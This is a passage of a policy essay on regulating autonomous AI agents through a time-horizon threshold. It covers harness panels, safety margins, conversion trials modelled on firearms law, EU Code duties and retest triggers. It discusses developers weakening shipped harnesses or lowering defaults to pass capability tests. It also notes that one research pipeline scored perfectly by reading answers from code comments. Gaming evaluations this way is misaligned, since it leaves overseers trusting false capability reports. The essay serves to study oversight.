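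Token budgets would distort g most. Larger budgets lengthened time horizons about sevenfold in AISI's cybersecurity tests. If g had to cover that increase too, the limit for the shipped product would be little more than an hour, and almost no useful agent would pass. It is better to run the shipped harness with the largest budget that an API customer could reasonably buy, and to use g only for differences in software.

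The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves a similar choice to developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part, a developer must include a safety margin when it judges whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to allow for "under-elicitation", meaning tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and for how accurate similar assessments have been. The Code doesn't set a number for the margin, and the developer must propose and justify one.

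Developers know most about their own models, but a developer whose product scores five hours has an interest in a factor below 1.6. A legislature could write a number into the law, which would be predictable but slow to change. A regulator that publishes its data seems the most sensible choice. It could record each product's shipped score and the best outside score anyone achieves in the following year, then set g high enough to have covered, say, 95% of past products. The data would also have to include products that their developers had weakened, or the factor would reflect only the products of honest developers.

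The regulator could also start with a high factor and let developers earn a lower one. For example, g might be 2 by default and fall to 1.2 if a panel test finds no outside harness that beats the developer's own. The makers of the two ordinary agents would then have a reason to pay for the panel.

### Giving a team a budget to convert the product

A conversion trial shows what somebody could build for this particular model, which neither a panel nor a margin does. The regulator gives a team a fixed amount of time, money and tools, and the team tries to push the model over the threshold. This would put into practice Aguirre's idea that a system counts as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it so.

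A hypothetical specification might give two programmers 20 working days, $50,000 of API use and any software the public can download. They have ordinary customer accounts, the developer's public documentation and one set of practice tasks. At the deadline they hand over a finished harness and can't change it afterwards. The tester runs the model in this harness on tasks the programmers have never seen, and the model fails if its time horizon is above eight hours.

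Using unseen tasks prevents the team from solving the tasks for the agent. Programmers could write a detailed plan for each practice task into the harness, and the score on those tasks would then measure the programmers' work. Such plans are useless on new tasks. A general instruction to plan, check and retry still helps, and its effect should count toward the score because a customer could use the same instruction for any job.

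Twenty working days is an arbitrary figure, but it has a precedent in the EU Code, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. The Code also requires enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to find software faults that would make a model look weaker than it is.

A successful trial is more informative than a failed one. If the team crosses the threshold, it has shown that conversion is possible within the allowance, and anyone can check the result by running the harness. If it doesn't, the conversion may be impossible within the allowance, or another team might have managed it. Suppose one competent team in five would succeed. A trial with one team would then miss the problem 80% of the time, and a trial with three independent teams would miss it about half the time. If 20 independent teams try after release,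 there is an almost 99% chance that at least one succeeds, and it can then publish its harness for others to use.

A team that depends on developers for its other work might not try very hard to cross the threshold. The regulator could choose the team and pay it a bonus for crossing. A large bonus would also reward tricks that exploit the scoring, so someone else would have to review the runs.

An automated search could replace the team. If the regulator fixed the search program, the model that drives it, the computing budget and the practice tasks, another laboratory could repeat the trial. This would work best against a developer that passed the test by leaving tools out of its harness. Different runs of the same search may still produce different harnesses, and a newer model may find a better one. A regulator that keeps the old search program for repeatability will increasingly underestimate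 what outsiders can do.

If the model's weights are open, the allowance can include further training as well as a new harness. The trial then gives a lower estimate of W(m, K), the most autonomy anyone could produce from the model for a cost of K.

### "Readily convertible" in firearms law

Firearms law has long had to deal with objects that aren't weapons but could easily be turned into them. In the United Kingdom, a "readily convertible" imitation firearm is subject to the same controls as a real one. The Law Commission's *Firearms Law* (2015) explains that an imitation is readily convertible if converting it takes no "special skill" and no tools beyond those commonly used for building and maintenance work at home. Like a conversion trial, this test limits the converter's resources, but it doesn't express the limits in numbers.

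The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded that the tools part of this test was out of date. People could by then buy specialised equipment online, but few of them used it for home maintenance, so imitations that had become easy to convert stayed outside the controls. A conversion trial with a fixed list of permitted software would become outdated in the same way, and faster. It would be safer to permit whatever the public can obtain on the day of the trial, even though a trial a year later might then give a different result.

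"Special skill" is also hard to apply to software. Writing a harness used to require a programmer, but coding agents can now do much of the work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in *Evo-Bench*. A trial meant to represent an unskilled user would have to let that user ask an AI for help.

English courts apply a different standard when they decide whether a weapon is a firearm. In a judgment published by The National Archives, the Court of Appeal said the test is whether the weapon can discharge a missile, even if only an expert could demonstrate it. It cited an earlier case about carbines that fired automatically only after a delicate operation by an expert. An autonomy rule could likewise be based on what the best engineers could achieve, or on what an ordinary user could achieve with ordinary tools. The results may differ greatly, so lawmakers have to choose which standard applies.

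In the United States, the Gun Control Act covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. The Supreme Court considered those words in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a dispute over a rule by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). The rule, *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms* (2022), extended firearms regulations to kits of parts that buyers assemble at home. It defines "readily" as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", and the eight factors it lists for deciding whether a process qualifies carry over quite naturally to AI.

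| ATF's factor | What it asks about a weapon | Equivalent in a conversion trial |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the work takes | Working days allowed |
| Ease | How difficult the work is | How many approaches fail before one works |
| Expertise | What knowledge and skills it takes | The team's qualifications |
| Equipment | What tools it takes | Software and hardware allowed |
| Parts availability | Whether extra parts are needed and easy to get | Whether suitable harnesses and tools are public |
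| Expense | What it costs | Budget for wages and tokens |
| Scope | How much of the object has to change | Whether the team changes settings, the harness or the weights |
| Feasibility | Whether the work would ruin the object | Whether the model still works properly afterwards |

The factors have no numerical limits or weights, so two people could disagree about whether a kit that takes ten minutes and an expensive machine qualifies.

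The Supreme Court avoided the problem by comparing one kit with a starter gun, which fires blanks to begin races and which the Act expressly covers. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court found that assembling the "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which might take half an hour, required no more time, effort, expertise or specialised tools than converting a starter gun. The Independent Institute, which criticises the decision, notes that the Court mentioned one kit that somebody had built in 21 minutes with common tools, and others that would take substantial effort and expertise.

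That 21-minute build was in effect a conversion trial, and an easy case. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) stresses that the Court rejected only the claim that the rule was invalid in every application, so particular kits may still fall outside the law. Ballotpedia quotes the Court as acknowledging that ambiguities may remain "at the outer boundaries".

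An autonomy rule could also use a reference case, such as treating a model as readily convertible if getting it over the threshold takes no more work than installing a named public harness and connecting it to the API. This would be clearer than a list of factors, but it would cover only easy conversions.

Under the ATF rule, a seller that asks the agency to classify an unfinished part or kit must also submit any templates, tools, instructions and marketing materials it supplies with it, according to the Congressional Research Service. An AI regulator could similarly include the developer's agent-building toolkit and guides in the trial. The ATF rule also excludes raw materials such as a block of metal, even though a skilled person with the right machines could make them into part of a gun. Without a similar exclusion for AI, a large enough allowance would make almost any model count as convertible.

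Exact limits also have a drawback, because a developer that knows the team will have 20 days can aim for a product that takes 25 days to convert. A vague standard makes that harder to plan, but honest developers can't tell in advance whether they comply. The Law Commission described problems with vagueness elsewhere in firearms law, where undefined terms led to longer trials, more expert witnesses and uncertainty about when to prosecute. A regulator could publish the limits but keep the tasks, the team and the team's methods secret.

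### What the EU Code already requires

European rules already expect developers of the most advanced models to look beyond their own harness. The European Commission describes the Code of Practice as a voluntary way for companies to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to cover about five to 15 companies.

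Appendix 3.2 of that chapter concerns elicitation. Developers have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art to reduce the risk of underestimating a model, for instance by adapting its harness, tools and computing budget or by training it further. They must meet two minimum standards:

- The evaluation must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario under study. A scenario with a well-funded criminal group calls for more effort than one with a lone amateur.
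- It must match the model's expected use, including equivalent harnesses and tools. The developer has to consider the systems it plans to put the model in. It also has to consider systems that people use with similar models, if it knows of them and can't rule out the same use of its own model.

Suppose a company releases a new coding model through its API and knows that customers ran the previous model in OpenClaw. It can hardly rule out that they will do the same with the new one, so it would need to evaluate the new model in OpenClaw or an equivalent harness, even though it neither made nor sells OpenClaw. Testing only the shipped product wouldn't satisfy Appendix 3.2. A company that released the model only inside its own product might have a better argument for ignoring OpenClaw, provided that outside software couldn't operate the product.

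The Code is less demanding in other ways. A developer doesn't have to consider harnesses for similar models that it doesn't know about, and the text doesn't define when a substitute harness is "equivalent". The developer runs the evaluation itself. The Code generally requires independent evaluators as well, but makes exceptions if the model is similar to one already judged safe or if the developer can't find anyone qualified.

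More importantly, the Code has no autonomy threshold. It lists the ability to operate autonomously among the possible sources of systemic risk, and requires developers to assess the risk that people lose control of a model. Each developer defines its own measurable levels of risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer of a model that could work alone for a week would comply if it had assessed the model properly and justified its safeguards. The eight-hour law would restrict the same model whatever its safeguards.

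Developers' public reports suggest that they have applied these standards unevenly. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared the published documents of eight developers with Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described relevant elicitation methods. Google DeepMind, for example, compared 43 45-minute runs with 16 two-hour runs on machine-learning tasks. OpenAI mentioned custom harnesses and further training but did not say which evaluations used them. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the institute found no mention of elicitation methods.

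A company may do more than it publishes, since the Code's detailed reports go to the EU's AI Office. The comparison also predates enforcement, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could demand information or access to a model. A regulator relying on developers' own elicitation would still need them to report which harnesses they tried, how long they worked on each, and every score they obtained.

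### Combining the designs

The three designs fail in different circumstances.

| | Harness panel | Margin | Conversion trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Several times that of one test, plus work on connections | One test, plus the research behind g | A test, plus weeks of engineering or a large automated search |
| Repeatability | Good if the tester keeps exact copies of the harnesses | As good as the shipped-product test | Poor with a human team, better with a fixed search program |
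| Deliberately weak shipped harness | Caught if another harness on the panel suits the model | Missed if the product is weak enough | Likely to be caught if the allowance is adequate |
| Wrongful failures | Caused by luck, cheating or a harness that few people can use | Products that score between T/g and T and have small gaps | Caused by an unrealistically large allowance |

A regulator could use the safety margin, which is cheap to apply, to decide which products need the more expensive tests. With a threshold of eight hours and g = 2, a product that scores above eight hours in its own harness is over the limit and needs no further test. A product that scores between four and eight hours, such as the five-hour one, is tested with a panel of outside harnesses. If its best score there is seven hours, the regulator orders a conversion trial, because a modest improvement would take it over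 the threshold.

Products below four hours are the main problem, because a deliberately weak harness would put a product in that range. The regulator could send a random sample of them to a panel, but this would deter few developers unless deliberate weakening carried a penalty. Running every product's model in at least one strong outside harness before release would be more effective. By the earlier estimate, that would cost about $10,000 in computing for each model, plus the work of connecting it properly.

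## Retesting after release and responsibility for harnesses built by others

The result of even a careful test applies only to the product as it was on the day of the test. A pass goes out of date if the developer changes the product, if someone else releases a better harness for the model, or if customers start using the model differently, for example by buying larger token budgets.

Adding time to the earlier notation shows which way the error tends to run. Let H(t) be the set of outside harnesses available at time t. The harness gap is then

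G(t) = max A(m, h, b) − A(m, h₀(t), b₀(t)), with h in H(t)

Published software seldom disappears, so H(t) grows, and for a fixed model and budget the first term can only stay the same or rise. The second term can rise or fall each time the developer updates its product. If the developer doesn't update it, the gap can widen but not shrink.

### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Most developers keep changing their products after release. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the releases of five open-source coding harnesses. They averaged from 1.5 to 18 releases a week, and Codex averaged 12.4. Many of these were previews. Alibaba's Qwen Code had 288 releases in 201 days, but the researchers had 35 to test after excluding previews and the earliest versions.

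They ran all 35 releases with the same Qwen model, hosted on their own server so that nobody could change it during the study. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice. Later releases did not solve significantly more tasks than earlier ones. The average success rate was 30.5%, and one of the earliest releases had the highest rate, 39%.

Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest, an increase of roughly 70%, which the paper's abstract describes as nearly double. The text the harness sends at the start had grown by about 8%, and newer releases needed 18% more exchanges with the model, each of which resends the whole conversation.

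The lack of a trend suggests that an old score for this harness would usually still be about right. But individual releases scored anywhere from 23% to 39%, though chance explains much of that range. The two runs of a release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in each release's average. With that much noise, the scores of 35 equally good releases would typically span about ten points. The actual span of 16 points suggests that some updates did change performance.

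Some updates changed token use abruptly. Between two releases a day apart, it rose by 52% while the success rate stayed at 26%. A later release more than doubled token use, and the success rate rose from 26% to 33%. The code behind both jumps had passed the project's automated checks, which are designed to detect broken software, not changes in how the agent works. For a customer on a plan with a fixed token budget, such an update can cut off long jobs that used to finish, so the product's time horizon can fall even if the harness is no worse.

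The study covers one harness and one fairly small model. Each run had a limit of ten minutes, and 45 of the 50 tasks would take a person less than an hour. New memory or planning features could matter more on longer tasks.

### What changed in Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code got worse for some users in spring 2026 although the models behind it had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three updates.

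On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because high effort sometimes made the product appear frozen. Users could change the setting back, but most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. On 26 March it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the program cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Together with other prompt changes, this instruction hurt the quality of the model's code. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

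None of these changes affected the API, so outside harnesses that called the model directly worked as before while the shipped product got weaker. The harness gap probably widened without any work by outsiders.

Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, and it had an ordinary reason for each change. But a developer trying to stay under an autonomy threshold could lower the same default before a test and restore it afterwards. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. The company has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code instead of the one it uses to test new features.

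Updates can also add autonomy that the developer has already built. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the code contained dozens of switches for features that appeared finished but hadn't shipped, including an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is idle. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code*, several of these switches were set to "false" in the published version. *Chapter 23* of an online guide to the code counts 89 switches and explains that the build process deletes the code a disabled switch controls.

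These features were therefore built but not shipped, so customers couldn't turn them on and testers wouldn't find them in the installed product. Only a test at the time of release would catch them. Other developers might ship a dormant feature and activate it from their servers without changing the version number. A duty to retest should cover any change in what the customer receives, however it is delivered.

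### When to test again

A full test is too slow to run on every release, even though doing so would keep the result current. METR's procedure takes one to two weeks, and Codex would have 12 to 25 newer releases in that time at its average pace. At 1,000 runs per test and about $10 per run, testing every release would cost more than $6 million a year.

Testing at a fixed interval is affordable but can miss temporary changes. Claude Code's medium default lasted 34 days, so a test held once every six months on a random date would have had less than a one-in-five chance of catching it. If the test had caught it, the low score would have remained the latest result for months after Anthropic restored the higher setting. A developer that knows the test date can also prepare for it, which is a good reason to choose the date at random and keep it secret.

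The regulator could instead order a new test when a public harness beats the shipped one by a set amount. That amount should depend on how close the product is to the threshold. If success falls by ten points with each doubling of task length, as in the earlier examples, a product with a time horizon of A hours reaches a threshold of T hours with a gain of 10 × log₂(T/A) points.

| Time horizon in the shipped harness | Gain needed to reach eight hours |
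|---|---|
| 3 hours | 14.2 points |
| 5 hours | 6.8 points |
| 6 hours | 4.2 points |
| 7 hours | 1.9 points |

If every product were retested only after a five-point gain, a harness could push the six-hour product over the threshold without triggering a test. The same trigger would lead to tests of the three-hour product that almost never changed the verdict. A better trigger for each product would be slightly below the gain that would take it over the threshold.

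Chance limits how small a gain can be used to trigger a retest. Suppose ten outside harnesses are exactly as good as the shipped one, and each gets a single run. Given the noise Liu and Han measured, the probability that at least one appears five points better is nearly 60% with 45 tasks and about 2% with 445. Even 445 tasks are too few to detect a two-point gain reliably, so a seven-hour product needs regular full tests whatever the public leaderboards show.

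Waiting for an incident before retesting is the cheapest and slowest option. An agent that works alone for two days may be far above the threshold, but if it harms no one, there is no incident to trigger a retest. The table compares how the four triggers would handle different kinds of change if each retest covered only the shipped product.

| Change | Every release | Every six months | Public harness ahead by a set amount | Incident |
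|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer lowers a default for a month | Caught | Probably missed | Caught if the gap widens enough | Missed |
| Developer adds a background assistant | Caught | Caught late | Missed, because the gap narrows | Caught only after harm |
| Outsider publishes a stronger harness | Missed | Missed | Caught if someone measures it | Caught only after harm |
| Customers buy larger token budgets | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught only after harm |

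No trigger catches everything, and three of them completely miss the change in customers' behaviour. The developer of a hosted model could report that change from its records of how long agents run without interruption, how many tokens they use per job and how many customers have switched off approvals.

A workable scheme might start with a short automated test of every stable release. Fifty runs would cost about $500 and reveal a large change, such as a 52% jump in token use, but not a small change in success rate. The developer would have to commission a full test before adding tools, removing stops, changing defaults or raising budgets, and the regulator would add a full test on an unannounced date each year. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that quality most often fell after changes to context management or to the part of the harness that communicates with the model, while changes to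 security features and extensions were usually harmless. That pattern comes from one project, but a regulator could use it to decide which updates to examine first.

### The EU Code after release

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already combines several of these triggers. Each developer that signs it writes a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer could name a condition such as a public harness that takes the model past eight hours.

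The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include further training, access to additional tools and more computing power per task. They also include material changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems, which would cover a strong harness built by others and a shift towards unattended work. Serious incidents and near misses count too, even if they involve a similar model from another company.

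If the developer itself changes the model in a way that calls for an updated report, it must finish that report and a full risk assessment before customers get the new version. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the six-month report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already judged acceptable.

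Under the Code, developers should carry out post-market monitoring between reports, gathering evidence about what the model can do and how people use it. A developer that puts the model in its own products has to monitor it there too. Suggested methods include watching software repositories and public forums, supporting public leaderboards, and analysing usage data in ways that protect privacy. A developer that followed these suggestions would probably notice a popular outside harness within weeks.

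The developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. These requirements partly address the worry that a developer could lock its model to one harness and keep researchers out, although the developer still sets the criteria for choosing evaluators.

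The Code's main weakness as a retest rule is that the developer first decides whether a change is material. A harness that adds two hours to the time horizon might or might not count, and the Code requires the update only within "a reasonable amount of time". It gives exact deadlines for serious incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property, but these start only after something has gone wrong.

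### Who answers for a stronger harness under EU law

The Code binds companies that provide models, but a stronger harness often comes from someone else. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent built on another company's model creates two regulated objects under the AI Act: the general-purpose model and the agent, which counts as an AI system. Different companies may be responsible for each. They also note that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

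Suppose a hosted model has a time horizon of five hours in its developer's harness and nine hours in a new harness built by someone else. The developer remains responsible for the model and, if the model has systemic risk, has to assess what people can do with it in other software, as the Code's rules on elicitation spell out. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. According to Riegler and colleagues, it can demand information and access and, if necessary, restrict a model's availability. This lets it put pressure on the model's developer even if it can't reach whoever built the harness.

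Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that sells the nine-hour agent may be the provider of a new AI system. The practical consequences depend on how customers use the agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems intended for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that writes ordinary software doesn't become high-risk by working alone for longer.

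The seller also doesn't become responsible for the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A harness involves no training, so it doesn't meet this test even if it nearly doubles the model's time horizon.

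The Commission drew this line because, in its view, the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such extensive retraining would change the risk. An unusually good harness could be just as hard to foresee, but the test doesn't account for it. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach the one-third mark and that the approach may change. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

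Article 25 of the AI Act offers another route. In Riegler and colleagues' summary, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. The original provider must then hand over documentation and allow testing. The seller would take on a provider's duties if it offered its nine-hour agent for screening job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk, but not if it sold the same agent to programmers.

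Even then, most of those duties have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

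A private user who builds a harness at home has almost no duties under the AI Act, because it exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the obligations of deployers. The Act's application to someone who only publishes harness code is less clear, since the code contains no model and its author may never run it for anyone else. Under the Act, a system or model is made available only if it is supplied in the course of "a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A hobbyist who shares code therefore probably falls outside this definition, while a company that gives away a harness to attract customers might not.

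| Party | Likely role under the AI Act | Duty to assess the nine-hour combination |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Provider of the model | Yes, if the model has systemic risk and the use is foreseeable |
| Company selling the agent | Provider of an AI system | Only for high-risk uses, and mostly from December 2027 |
| Private user | None in practice | None |
| Publisher of the harness code | Unclear | No clear duty |

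### The case for a duty on harness assemblers

Riegler and colleagues argue that the law has no clear role for the builder of a harness, whom they call the "harness assembler". They think the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it and can foresee what it will do. They see the same principle in Article 25 and two other EU laws. The Cyber Resilience Act makes a manufacturer responsible for the security of the whole product, including free components written by others. The revised Product Liability Directive can treat a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer.

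Their evidence is a small experiment in which they planted nine security flaws in a short program and searched for them with a model of 1.2 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The full pipeline, which combined the model with conventional analysis tools and handmade test material, found all nine. Without the handcrafted parts, the model produced no working demonstration of any flaw. It pointed to two of the nine faulty lines and correctly named the type of flaw for only one of them. The full pipeline's score therefore mostly measured ordinary software rather than the model.

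Riegler and colleagues acknowledge that they revised the pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other programs. An early version reached 100% by reading the answers from comments in the code. They also tested only one size of model in this experiment, so they can't say whether a larger one would need the extra parts. Most of the harness gaps measured for leading models are within five points, which suggests that a larger model would need those parts much less. The experiment shows that a harness can supply nearly all of a system's ability, but not that this is typical of the models an autonomy threshold would target.

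One objection is that existing duties already cover the assembler, because anyone who puts an AI system into service is a provider. Riegler and colleagues reply that a harness built for evaluation may never reach the market, that Article 25 presupposes an existing high-risk system, and that the rules for general-purpose models apply to the model's developer. This reply is convincing for evaluators and people who publish code, but weaker for a company that sells an agent, which is already a system provider. That company has no duty to measure autonomy, but a legislature could add one without inventing a new category.

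Riegler and colleagues accept the other objection, that hostile builders will ignore any duty. The duty they propose would apply to evaluators, companies that integrate models into products, and others who report or rely on capability figures, so that those figures describe the system somebody tested. They think restrictions on model access are still necessary against attackers, and they leave open who should pay when a harness causes harm.

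They also think the model's developer should keep some of the responsibility. They want the developer to publish the model's score as a lower bound on what it can do, along with the test conditions, and to keep monitoring wherever the developer still controls access.

For an autonomy threshold, this division of duties would work best with commercial products. A company that sold the nine-hour agent would have to test it in its own harness, with its own token budget, and the agent would exceed the eight-hour limit. The model's developer could keep selling its five-hour product. If a hobbyist published the same harness for free, there would be no seller to regulate, and thousands of customers might each connect it to the API. The regulator could then turn to the developer of a hosted model, which can cap token budgets or close accounts, but nobody could do either for an open-weight model.
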